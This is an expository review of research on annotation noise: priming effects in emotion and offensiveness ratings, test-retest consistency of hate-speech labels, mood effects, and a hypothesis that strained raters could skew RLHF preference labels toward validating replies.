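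Two other findings fit a habit of scoring high or low as well as they fit priming. The bias was largest when the sentence was the opposite of the preceding run, but someone who gives everything a 6 or a 7 will also differ most from other people on sentences that others find negative. In the table above, the pattern 1, 7, 7 has almost no bias, though the last two scores were as high as possible. Priming by those two sentences should have raised the next score, unless the earlier 1 cancelled it out. If habit is the cause, the bias should be near zero, because a rater who uses both ends of the scale has no general habit of scoring high.

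In a follow-up, *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*, Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with 890,851 English annotations and 147,949 Mandarin ones. The pattern appeared in both languages, and also when raters chose an emotion from a list. English-language raters who had recently chosen only "happy" chose it again about 80% of the time, more often than other raters chose it for the same sentences.

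The follow-up examined individual raters but did not subtract each rater's usual level. It covered only the 177 of 14,363 English-language raters who had at least five scores that came after a run of very high or very low ones, which selects the people most likely to have extreme habits. The researchers grouped these raters by how well they agreed with others and found that the less reliable ones seemed more strongly affected by low runs. That could mean they are easier to prime, or that people who always score low also agree poorly with others.

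The counts in the 2025 paper also suggest that the order of clips was not completely random. After a rater gave a run of 6s and 7s for valence, the other raters' average for the next sentence was 5 or more in 63% of cases, compared with 19% after a run of middling scores. If the order were random, one rater's earlier scores should not predict other raters' scores for the next sentence. Perhaps some sessions drew on more cheerful clips, or raters with similar habits often scored the same ones. Prime bias subtracts the other raters' average, so this pattern does not create a bias by itself, but it makes the groups harder to compare.

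### Comparing people with themselves

Smaller experiments control for people's rating habits by comparing each person with themselves, and they still find that judgements shift towards the previous item. In *A shared mechanism for facial expression in human faces and face pareidolia*, Alais, Xu and colleagues (2021) had 15 students rate 40 faces from very angry to very happy, eight times each in random order. They compared each rating with the same student's average for that face, which removes the student's habits and the differences between faces. Students rated a face as happier than usual after a somewhat happier one, and angrier than usual after a somewhat angrier one.

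As a check, Alais and colleagues repeated the analysis using the next face instead of the previous one, and found no significant effect. The next face cannot have influenced a rating already given. The podcast researchers could run a similar check by grouping annotations first by how other people rated the previous sentence, then by how they rated the next one.

The students also rated photographs of objects that look like faces, and each object affected the rating of the next in the same way. When the researchers mixed faces and objects, an object's expression influenced the rating of the next face. A quarter-second glimpse of an angry-looking object is unlikely to have put anyone in a bad mood, so mood probably doesn't explain the effect.

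Van der Burg, Baart and colleagues (2024), in *Opposing serial dependencies revealed for sequences of auditory emotional stimuli*, found that the effect can reverse. They used seven recordings of one Dutch sentence, "His girlfriend arrived by plane", spoken in tones ranging from happy to fearful. Listeners rated each recording from 1 (happy) to 7 (fearful). The table shows the average rating after a fearful recording and after a happy one.

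| What listeners did with the previous recording | After fearful | After happy |
|---|---|---|
| Rated it | 4.20 | 4.01 |
| Heard it, knowing they would not rate it | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Heard it, then learned whether to rate it | 4.19 | 4.03 |

Listeners' ratings shifted towards the previous recording when they had rated it or had been ready to, and away from it when they had only heard it. Van der Burg and colleagues suggest that hearing an emotion pushes the next rating away from it, while deciding how to rate it pulls the next rating towards it. Mood cannot easily explain this difference, because if a fearful voice made listeners uneasy, it should have done so whether or not they had to rate it.

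*Time, space and feature similarity determine attractive and repulsive serial biases* extends this work to judgements of how trustworthy a face looks, which can also shift towards or away from the previous face.

### Headlines and translations

Text gives less consistent results. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, tested several sets of crowdsourced labels with a model of this form:

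score = a + b × previous score + c × reference score + error

The reference score comes from experts or from the average of many workers. Scores move toward the previous one when b is positive and away from it when b is negative. For some tasks, the researchers also adjusted for each worker's general tendency, the step missing from the podcast studies.

The closest task to labelling offensive comments was rating news headlines for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise. None of the six emotions showed a significant effect. When Mathur and colleagues combined all the ratings, b was −0.03, and the effect was not significant among workers who agreed well with the experts. The dataset had only 100 headlines, each rated by ten workers. Workers also gave six other ratings between anger scores, which could have weakened any influence.

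The effect was negative when workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, perhaps because people expect the answers to alternate, as gamblers expect red after a run of black. The effect was positive for ratings of machine translations. Among good workers, b was 0.03, and it fell from 0.044 in the first third of a batch to 0.015 in the last third. Workers may have settled on how to use the scale by then.

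All the workers on a batch of translations saw the same order, so averaging their scores did not remove the effect of the previous translation. Translations that followed a good one scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than those that followed a bad one when one worker's scores were used, and 0.12 higher when the scores of 15 workers were averaged. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in quality, because each translation always followed the same one.

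### Why models can do well on biased labels

Martinez-Lucas and colleagues also tested how the bias they estimated affects software that recognises emotion in speech. They sorted sentences by bias, sampled different parts of the range so that each had the same distribution of labels, and trained models on those parts. They measured performance with the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predictions match the labels exactly and falls when predictions are too high, too low or badly ordered. The table shows average results on test sentences from the full range of bias.

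| Training sentences | Arousal, 2023 | Arousal, 2025 | Valence, 2023 | Valence, 2025 | Dominance, 2023 | Dominance, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 20% of bias | 0.586 | 0.640 | 0.196 | 0.397 | 0.423 | 0.549 |
| Highest 20% of bias | 0.544 | 0.642 | 0.169 | 0.339 | 0.386 | 0.538 |
| Middle 20% | 0.448 | 0.615 | 0.190 | 0.322 | 0.279 | 0.530 |
| Bias within 0.02 of zero | 0.472 | 0.602 | 0.223 | 0.294 | 0.277 | 0.522 |

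Models trained on biased sentences did better on arousal and dominance in both studies, though by much less in 2025. For valence, training on sentences with almost no bias gave the best model in 2023 and the worst in 2025. The valence results also varied a lot between training runs, so neither ranking is very reliable.

Martinez-Lucas and colleagues first suggested that priming pushes labels towards the extremes and that models are more certain about extreme emotions. Their 2025 data contradicted the second claim, since most models were more certain about neutral speech. The advantage of the biased labels came mainly from sentences with extreme labels, at least for arousal and dominance, but the researchers could not fully explain it. They speculate that people who have no recent sentence to compare with may judge a clip by its volume or accent instead, which would teach a model the wrong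 thing.

The biased sentences may also differ in ways unrelated to priming. In the 2023 study, agreement on valence, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (which corrects for chance), was 0.29 and 0.19 for the two biased groups and about 0.57 for the two unbiased ones. Shifts of a fraction of a point on a seven-point scale are hardly big enough to cause that gap. A more likely explanation is that the biased groups contained more scores from people with unusual scoring habits, though alpha also depends on how varied the sentences are.

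A model can perform better without the labels being better, because the test labels came from the same annotation process. The score measures how well the model predicts what raters said, including their shared errors. If irritable annotators marked every comment with a swear word as offensive, a model could easily learn that rule and do very well on test labels from the same annotators. In the 2025 study, biased sentences were also easier to predict for models trained on unbiased sentences.

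*MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019) compared workers' emotion ratings of recorded speech when the sentences were in their original order and when they were shuffled. Workers agreed more closely when the sentences were shuffled, and a model could predict those ratings more easily. But the ratings from the original order were closer to what the speakers had reported feeling, so the earlier sentences were useful evidence of the speakers' emotions.

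### A score for lingering emotion

In *Affective Priming Score*, Gutierrez Maestro, Banaee and Loutfi (2025) introduced a method for finding priming in recordings of the body instead of in labels. They used two public datasets in which people watched a series of emotional film clips while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Each moment of recording is labelled with the emotion of the clip on screen. If sadness from one clip lingers into a neutral one, the recording may still show sadness although its label is "neutral".

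The method compares each moment with earlier recordings from the same session. It measures the distance to three averages: *s* for recordings with the same emotion label, *p* for those with the previous clip's emotion, and *o* for all others. The score is:

score = e^(−p/0.1) / (e^(−s/0.1) + e^(−p/0.1) + e^(−o/0.1))

For example, if s is 1.0, p is 0.9 and o is 1.2, the score is 0.71. Swapping s and p lowers the score to 0.26. Gutierrez Maestro and colleagues removed every moment that scored above 0.7, about a tenth of the data.

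In the dataset with three emotions, this roughly halved the share of moments that one type of model mislabeled with the previous clip's emotion, from 17.3% to 8.4%, and accuracy rose from 77% to 84%. In the dataset with seven emotions, such mistakes fell significantly in only one of four sessions, and accuracy fell in two.

Fewer mistakes of this kind do not prove that the score detects priming. A moment can resemble the previous emotion because the recording is ambiguous, and removing ambiguous data usually helps a model. The researchers had no independent record of which moments were primed, and they did not compare their method with removing other difficult moments.

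The method would not detect affected labels in a set of tweets, because the words of a tweet, unlike a viewer's brain activity, do not change with what came before. The idea could still be useful if researchers recorded annotators' bodily reactions as they read. That would test whether the feeling lasts from one item to the next, which ratings alone cannot show.

### From emotions to offensive comments

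The within-person experiments make it plausible that the comments around a comment affect its label. The effect in speech was small. Average ratings after a fearful recording and after a happy one differed by 0.19 points, compared with about 3.5 points between the happiest and most fearful recordings.

In the additive model, a shift of the same fraction of the scale would raise a comment's score by 0.16 after a hostile comment and lower it by 0.16 after a friendly one. The comment at 4.8 would have a 47% chance of being labeled "offensive" after a hostile comment and a 24% chance after a friendly one. If each annotator saw the comments in a different order, these shifts would mostly cancel out across annotators but would add noise to individual labels.

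The direction of the effect is much less certain, because judging how a speaker feels is different from judging whether a comment is acceptable. The evidence on text leans towards contrast, in both the 2022 hate speech experiment and the annotator's remark in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*. Van der Burg's results could explain why people found other statements less offensive after reading hateful comments that they had not rated for offensiveness. They do not explain the 2022 result, because those annotators had labelled the previous tweet.

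The tweets labelled in batches of 50 could help settle this, because the annotators of each tweet often disagreed about the previous one. Researchers could compare annotators who had just chosen "offensive" with those who had not, adjusting for how often each person used that label in the rest of the batch.

The podcast data could support a more direct test of mood, because they record when each rater worked. The English-language raters averaged about five sessions each. If a rater scores clips half a point lower than other raters in one session and the same as them in another, a stable habit can't explain the change. Mood might explain it, but so might tiredness or a different selection of clips.

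## The same annotators asked again weeks later

Researchers can measure occasion noise by having annotators label the same items again once they have had time to forget their first answers. This shows whether people's judgements shift enough to change their labels, but it doesn't show why they shift.

Few developers run retests. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported intra-annotator agreement. Most of those that gave enough detail had repeated the items within one session, so annotators may have remembered their earlier choices.

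### Ninety-six comments, twice

Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, recruited 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English. Each labelled 96 comments as hateful or not, half in German and half in English. The instructions defined hateful language as language that threatens or demeans people because of their identity, and annotators otherwise used their own judgement. Between two and eight weeks later, 28 of them labelled the comments again. The main results cover the 22 who passed every attention check, but the figures for all 28 were similar.

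On average, these annotators repeated their earlier label for a comment 74.5% of the time (kappa 0.49). Two different annotators agreed 64.2% of the time, only about ten percentage points less often.

Individual annotators matched between 20.0% and 91.6% of their own earlier labels. The lowest figure is odd, because someone who tossed a coin for every comment would still match about half. Perhaps this annotator called nearly everything hateful in one round and only the most blatant comments hateful in the other. There may also have been an error in matching up the two rounds. Without this person, the average would be about 77%.

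The experiment also tested the effect of language by showing half the comments in the other language in the second round. The researchers expected less agreement on those, because people tend to find swearwords weaker in a second language and sometimes take different moral positions in it. Agreement was slightly higher instead, at 76.9% compared with 72.3% for comments in the same language.

This difference is probably not a real effect. Eight of the 22 annotators were more consistent when the language stayed the same. Even if the other 14 were all more consistent when it changed, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time. The two conditions also seem to have contained different comments, so one set may have been easier. Still, the result suggests that memory did not inflate agreement much, because people repeating remembered answers should have been more consistent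 when the wording was identical.

### From agreement to an error rate

Suppose an annotator has a usual answer for each comment and departs from it with probability e on each occasion. Their two labels match if they give the usual answer both times or depart from it both times:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e² = 1 − 2e(1 − e)

Solving for e gives:

e = (1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

For an agreement of 0.745, the square root is 0.7 and e is 0.15, so about one label in seven differs from the annotator's usual answer. This is lower than the 25.5% of pairs that did not match, because a mismatch can come from either label.

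The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- There are only two possible labels. With three, an annotator could depart from the usual answer twice and still give two different labels.
- The usual answer stays the same between rounds. If someone really changes their mind, the formula counts it as error.
- Departures in the two rounds are independent. If people remember and repeat an unusual answer, the true e is higher than the estimate.
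- Every annotator has the same e for every comment.

The last assumption is certainly false. At the opposite extreme, annotators might label 51% of comments at random, as if by coin toss, and give each of the others the same label every time. Agreement would again be 74.5%, but the average e would be about 0.26, so 0.15 is a low estimate of the average.

Asking people the same question many times gives a more direct measurement. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. In their second study, they analysed the answers of 52 people who faced six of these choices up to 20 times over two weeks. People departed from their own most common answer 1% of the time or less in the three choices on which nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time in the three controversial ones.

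This fits the additive model, in which small influences matter only near the cut-off. People's answers were also less stable when, by their own priorities, the two patients had nearly equal overall claims. Unusual answers took longer than usual ones, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 in one controversial choice, so haste does not seem to explain the instability.

In the bilingual study, majority labels were steadier than individual labels, matching in 88.4% of cases, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. But if all 22 annotators had the same usual answer and each departed from it at the 15% error rate, the majority would almost never change, whereas about one majority label in nine did. Either many of these comments must have divided the group almost evenly, so that a few changed labels changed the majority, or a shared shift must have moved many people in one direction.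 The agreement figures cannot distinguish these explanations, but the individual labels are public, so researchers could check whether most changes went the same way.

### How much could be mood

Mood can account for only part of the 0.15, because misclicks, tiredness, the influence of neighbouring comments and real changes of opinion also contribute. Annotators may also learn as they work, so a changed label may be an improvement. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) studied this learning by having people label the same texts before and after the main annotation work.

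If every annotator had been in a bad mood in the second round only, and the mood had the average effect of induced disgust, a comment that split annotators evenly would have gained about four "hateful" labels per hundred. In the bilingual study, about 25 labels per hundred changed, so mood would need a much stronger effect than induced disgust to explain most of the changes.

People are also inconsistent on tasks that involve little emotion. For *Consistency is Key*, 16 annotators did four tasks twice, two weeks apart. Each task had 50 items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

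| Task | Same annotator, two weeks apart | Two different annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it or neither? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does a phrase refer to anything? | 80.5% | 76.2% |

The formula applies to the first and last tasks, which had two possible labels. It gives an e of 0.15 for offensiveness and 0.11 for whether a phrase refers to anything. A bad mood is unlikely to make people harsher about grammar, so most of the instability in the offensiveness labels probably has a cause other than mood. But mood could still make people careless in every task, and some tasks may have had harder items than others.

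The direction of the changes would be more informative than their number, because a harsher mood should add more "offensive" labels than it removes. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* reports the direction for a different subjective label, "annoying", using 80 hidden repeats for each of two annotators. One annotator kept the same label on 61 items, changed three to "annoying" and changed four from "annoying" to something else. The other kept the same label on 67 items, changed two to "annoying" and changed none from it. These changes are too few to rule out a modest shift, but they look more like ordinary inconsistency than a steady move towards harshness.

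The time between rounds is less useful for detecting the effect of mood than one might expect. If moods last from minutes to days, labels from the same sitting should match more often than labels from different weeks, and waiting longer than a few days should make little further difference. The evidence roughly fits this pattern. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, had workers score words and phrases from very negative to very positive on a nine-point scale. Workers gave a different score in 37% of repeats, and did so more often as the gap grew from minutes to days. In the bilingual study, agreement did not clearly fall further between two and eight weeks, though few annotators had the longer gaps. But forgetting would produce the same pattern, because people remember their answers for a while, and once they have forgotten them, a longer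 wait makes no difference.

### Lasting disagreement and wavering

Retests can also show whether annotators disagree because they hold different lasting views or because their own answers change over time. The next table illustrates this with three invented comments.

| Comment | Same annotator twice | Two different annotators |
|---|---|---|
| *Clear*: everyone chooses "hateful" 98% of the time | 96% | 96% |
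| *Subjective*: half choose "hateful" 95% of the time, and half choose "not hateful" 95% of the time | 90% | 50% |
| *Ambiguous*: everyone chooses "hateful" half the time | 50% | 50% |

Subjective and ambiguous comments look the same after one round of labels, because annotators disagree about both. A second round separates them, since people with settled views repeat their answers. Lasting differences in values therefore make a comment look more subjective, while a passing mood makes it look more ambiguous because the annotator's answer may change when the mood does.

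In a fourth combination, annotators agree with one another but not with their own earlier labels. This could happen if their judgments all shifted in the same way between the two rounds. Either round would look reliable by itself. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) similarly warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement* that annotators may agree because they all misunderstand a concept in the same way.

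The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the bilingual study as a whole. Let W be how often one annotator's two labels differ, and D how often two annotators' usual answers differ:

disagreement between annotators = D(1 − W) + (1 − D)W

Different annotators disagreed on 35.8% of comments, and W was 25.5%, so D, the disagreement that would remain if nobody had wavered, is about 21%. Lasting differences therefore account for a bit more than half of the disagreement. This again assumes the same e for every annotator and comment. In the extreme version with coin tosses, lasting disagreement would be only about 10%.

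The estimate for the offensiveness task in *Consistency is Key* is lower still. Labels differ 32% of the time, while usual answers differ about 12% of the time. These figures show that a single round of labels can make people's values seem further apart than they are. Because the researchers deliberately chose difficult items, the figures do not show that most disagreement about offensive language is temporary.

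Classifying individual comments this way is much harder. In the bilingual study, the comments that divided annotators also tended to be those on which they contradicted themselves (r = 0.62), so the two measures overlap a good deal. For *Consistency is Key*, two researchers marked each item as straightforward, subjective or ambiguous. Their judgements did not significantly match the patterns of agreement, and the paper concludes that its experiments failed to validate the method.

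That failure may be due as much to the test as to the idea. The two researchers agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.26 for offensive language), so their judgments were an unreliable standard for the method to match. Sixteen annotators are also too few to measure self-agreement on a single item well. If an item's true rate of self-agreement is 74%, the observed rate will fall below 63% or above 85% about a third of the time by chance. Such chance differences could account for about half of the variation between the offensive-language items.

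*ConvAbuse* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Rieser, 2021) gives a better example of lasting disagreement. Eight gender studies students labelled messages people had sent to chatbots. They agreed poorly with one another about whether abuse was explicit or implicit (Krippendorff's alpha 0.26) but were moderately consistent with their own earlier labels. Some annotators may, for instance, see an insult phrased as a question, such as "are you stupid", as less direct. A majority vote here would hide a real difference in how people understand the label.

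### Trained experts and Estonian texts

The same students were much more consistent when judging whether a message was abusive at all. Their intra-annotator kappa was 0.89, compared with 0.49 in the bilingual study. If about 20% of the repeated messages were abusive, as in the full dataset, that kappa implies raw agreement of about 96% and an e of about 0.02.

Abercrombie and colleagues point out that these annotators were experts working under closer supervision. Before the main task, they had labelled three practice batches and discussed the items they disagreed on. The messages may have been easier too. Most were harmless, and different students agreed well on which were abusive (alpha 0.69). The gap between the two studies therefore can't be taken as the effect of training.

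Even an expert's labels can be unstable. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes one expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and labelled each episode's role in the story, three times at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The divisions were fairly stable, but kappa for the labels was only 0.17 to 0.29, although the expert had invented the labels. In two of the myths, the expert often began the same label one step earlier or later than before. Such changes affect runs of neighbouring episodes, whereas the simple error model treats each change as independent. This was one person doing an unusual task, so the figures are weak evidence about labelling abuse.

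In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two annotators scored 250 texts for subjectivity from 0 to 100, then scored them again four months later. Each annotator's new scores correlated only moderately with their own old ones (0.58 and 0.42), but the two sets of new scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68).

The second result could have occurred without a shared shift. The researchers had chosen 220 of the texts because one person's original score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Some of those scores were probably flukes that were unlikely to recur, so the new scores would agree better with each other and less well with the old ones even if nobody's standards had changed. For the same reason, the figures understate how stable the annotators' scores would be on ordinary texts.

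One annotator thought some scores had changed because of a contrast with the preceding texts. Another said that working from home might have affected the scores. Neither remembered their original scores, so these explanations are guesses. But if neighbouring texts do influence scores, a new random order will change some scores even when the annotator's mood is the same.

### Larger retests and changed minds

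The largest of these retests, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), again concerned kidneys. It analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. Six choices appeared twice in every session. People departed from their own most common answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and more often when the trade-offs were harder.

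These rates are somewhat too low, because the most common answer is identified from the same few responses used to calculate them. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would appear to depart from their usual answer about 34% of the time, although the true e was 50%.

Some people may have changed their minds between sessions rather than just wavered. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less (the correlation between time and agreement was −0.12), whereas random wavering alone should not make agreement fall over time. The more consistent people also came to rely more on whichever factor mattered most to them. They could have been settling on a considered view or taking a shortcut because they were tired, and it's impossible to tell which from their choices alone.

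Scores on a scale change more often than binary answers do. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people to rate six dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, and to rate them again six to eight days later. On average, 49% of participants changed their rating of a dilemma, but only 14% moved from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other. A dataset that records only "hateful" or "not hateful" could miss many changes too small to cross the cut-off.

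People's comparisons of chatbot answers are also unstable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%), but in only 17 of the 29 (59%) where their first preference had been slight. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined 44 cases in which someone had given different scores to an identical chatbot answer. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. The paper attributed only one case to a genuine change of preference. Its other categories were having no real opinion, forming one on the spot, and measurement problems. Mood could play a part in any of these three.

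None of the retests of offensive or hateful language recorded annotators' mood in both rounds. A mood question would be easy to add, and it would let researchers check whether people whose mood had worsened used "hateful" more often the second time. With an e of 0.15, chance alone would typically change one annotator's share of "hateful" labels by about five percentage points over 96 comments. The disgust experiments suggest a mood effect of about two to four points, which would be too small to detect in one person but might be detectable in a few hundred. A study with only one score per annotator would need 3,700 people, far more than a retest, because a retest compares each person with themselves.

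## Strained raters and the preference labels used to train language models

Developers also use people's comparisons of chatbot answers to train language models, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The larger the gap between two scores, the higher the predicted chance that a rater picks the higher-scoring answer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Anything that consistently sways raters, even something unrelated to quality, can therefore affect the model's replies.

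*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that distress could sway raters in this way. Suppose a user writes that a close friend has stopped speaking to them. One answer has three paragraphs telling the user that their hurt is justified, while the other offers a sentence of sympathy and then suggests how to get in touch. A rater who would normally choose the second answer might prefer the first after months of stressful work. Raters often share employers, schedules and reading material, so many of them could shift in the same direction. The cause would be lasting strain rather than a mood that passes within days.

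This is a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim that strain has affected the training of any particular model.

### Why more labels do not remove the shift

Let p₀ be the chance that an unstrained rater picks the more validating of two answers, meaning the one that does more to tell users their feelings are justified. Let f be the fraction of labels that raters give under strain, and δ the amount by which strain raises that chance. The average chance is then:

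average = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

The shift does not depend on the number of labels, so collecting a million instead of a thousand only gives a more precise estimate of p₀ + fδ. The shift remains even if raters work independently, as long as strain shifts their labels in the same direction on average. As with the emotion-recognition models, testing the reward model on labels from the same raters would not reveal the problem.

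Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15. Raters give one label in five under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the validating answer by 15 percentage points. The average rises by 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.03, so if unstrained raters would split evenly, 53% of labels now favour the validating answer. Reward models commonly convert such percentages into scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

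reward difference = ln(p / (1 − p))

This is zero when p is 0.50 and about 0.12 when p is 0.53.

Training can then enlarge the effect. In an idealised version of training, a reward difference between two answers multiplies the odds of the model producing the higher-reward answer rather than the other by e^(reward difference / λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model. A difference of 0.12 in favour of the validating answer raises its odds by 13% if λ is 1, and more than triples them if λ is 0.1.

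But a weak penalty enlarges every preference, including the sound ones. If 70% of raters prefer an answer, it has a reward advantage of 0.85, and a λ of 0.1 would multiply its odds by nearly 5,000. A shift of 0.12 would therefore matter mostly when raters otherwise like two answers about equally.

### Correlation among raters

Correlation among raters causes a different problem by reducing the information their labels provide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters who give one label each and work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels from the same group. The design effect is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

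The expected shift is still 0.03, but it becomes much harder to detect because the standard error of the percentage choosing the validating answer grows from 1.6 points to 7.2. Chance alone would then move the result by three points or more about two-thirds of the time.

The assumed correlation is also much larger than the other two assumptions imply. Suppose strain is the only thing that raters in a group have in common, and that it affects either everyone in a group or nobody. The correlation would then be:

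ρ = δ² × f(1 − f) / (p(1 − p)) = 0.0036 / 0.249 ≈ 0.014

With that value, 1,000 raters would count as about 258 independent ones instead of 48. Reaching 0.1 would require other shared influences, such as training or local customs. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that nobody has directly measured this correlation among preference raters.

### Five predictions and an audit

The hypothesis leads to five predictions, most of which outsiders cannot yet test:

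| Prediction | What a test needs |
|---|---|
| Raters prefer validating answers more strongly the longer their total exposure to the content | Companies' records of individual raters |
| Strongly validating replies are most common for prompts about trauma or loneliness and least common for neutral questions, to a degree that varies between models | Replies from publicly available models |
| Models differ most on trauma-related prompts if their raters came from different populations and worked under different conditions | Models with known rater conditions |
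| On distress prompts, affected models validate feelings much more than they steer users towards help or solutions | Models with known rater conditions |
| When a prompt is on the border between refusal and support, such as a mention of suicidal thoughts, affected models tend to offer support instead of a stock refusal | Models with known rater conditions |

The proposed audit examines models' replies instead of raters' choices. It uses 200 prompts, with 50 each about trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Auditors would collect at least five replies to each prompt from every model, then use software to measure such things as clinical language and how early validation appears. One of the measures is:

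validation-to-redirection ratio = (V + 1) / (R + 1)

V is the number of sentences that affirm the user's feelings, and R is the number that introduce coping strategies, resources or solutions. A reply with five validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 3, and a reply with two of each scores 1.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot study comparing three versions of Tulu 3 8B, an openly available model, saved at successive stages of training. The pilot can show whether the measures work and whether validating replies are concentrated on distress prompts. It can't show that strained people caused the pattern, because another language model, GPT-4o, judged the newly generated answer pairs used in Tulu's preference training. It could still show whether a style of reply passes from one model to another through preference labels.

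Even a clear result would leave several possible causes. The audit's baseline is a model trained to be about equally warm on every topic, which is a weak baseline. Validation would also be concentrated on distress prompts if a company deliberately made its model gentle with grieving users, or if unstrained raters simply liked sympathy in sad conversations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recognise that deliberate design, differences in training data and instructions added later could all matter, and that identifying strain as the cause requires data on raters or a controlled experiment.

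Companies could test the hypothesis more directly by checking their own preference data for changes in a rater's choices during a session, or after a run of disturbing prompts, while adjusting for the topic, the model version and the guidelines. Stable choices would count against the hypothesis.

### From distress to a liking for validation

The assumed δ of 0.15 is large compared with the effects measured in laboratories. Moving an even split to 65% takes a shift of about 0.39 standard deviations, three and a half times the average effect of induced disgust on moral judgement. An effect as large as in the disgust experiments would make δ about 0.04. With f still at 0.20, the average would move by 0.008 and the reward difference would be about 0.03. Months of strain could well affect people more than disgust induced in an experiment, but nobody has shown that the effect is as large as 0.15.

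Comparing two answers also removes some effects of mood. If a bad mood lowers a rater's opinion of both answers by half a point, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the choice. Strain changes the choice only if it changes how much the rater values something that one answer offers more of, such as sympathy. Evidence that bad moods make people harsher therefore doesn't show that moods change preference labels.

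Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk base the predicted direction partly on attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and safety. But a rater judges comfort offered to someone else. Strain could also make raters impatient with long, sympathetic replies, or dull their reactions, as exposure to hate speech may have done in Soral's experiment. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, cite an earlier study in which content moderators described feeling cynical, desensitised and detached. If strain made some raters want more validation and others less, the average δ could be close to zero or negative.

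Researchers could test the direction of the effect without company data by randomly assigning raters to a stressful or a neutral task, then having everyone compare the same pairs of answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest studies of this kind, with ethical review because they risk retraumatising people. A short stressful task would be only a weak substitute for months of difficult work.

### Strain among moderators and data workers

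The evidence that strain is common is much better, although most of it concerns content moderators, who decide whether posts may stay online. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) surveyed 166 moderators recruited through international contractors. On questionnaires, 25.9% scored above the cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% above the cut-off for probable depression. The moderators spent an average of three hours a day on potentially distressing material.

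These questionnaires probably overstate how many people have PTSD. Five of the 19 US moderators in a second sample scored above the PTSD cut-off, but trained interviewers diagnosed PTSD in only one. The moderators' own reports of PTSD symptoms did not differ significantly from those of 26 data labellers and technical support workers, whose jobs were not expected to involve distressing content, but the interviewers rated the moderators' symptoms as much more severe (d = 1.50). It would therefore be risky to assume that ordinary preference raters are as strained as moderators.

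Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 moderators at one company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4%. About 80% of the company's moderators took part, so the result is unlikely to come mainly from distressed moderators being more willing to respond. But half of the 89 who had moved to moderation from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing.

The two studies differ on whether more exposure goes with more strain, which matters for the prediction about raters' total exposure. Spence and DeMarco found that moderators who saw distressing content daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. Gauthier and colleagues found that daily hours of distressing content did not significantly predict the severity of PTSD or depression. But they also adjusted for how much intrusive memories of the work upset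 people. Exposure could cause harm partly through such memories, so the adjustment may have hidden some of its effect.

Strain from moderating content could affect preference labels if the same people do both jobs. Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, surveyed 134 data workers in Kenya. Sixty-seven moderated content, 33 checked user preferences for systems such as chatbots, and 60 saw graphic content every day. Many did several kinds of work, but the published totals don't show how many of the 33 preference workers also moderated content, which could be anywhere from none to all. The participants volunteered through a data workers' collective, so they may not be typical.

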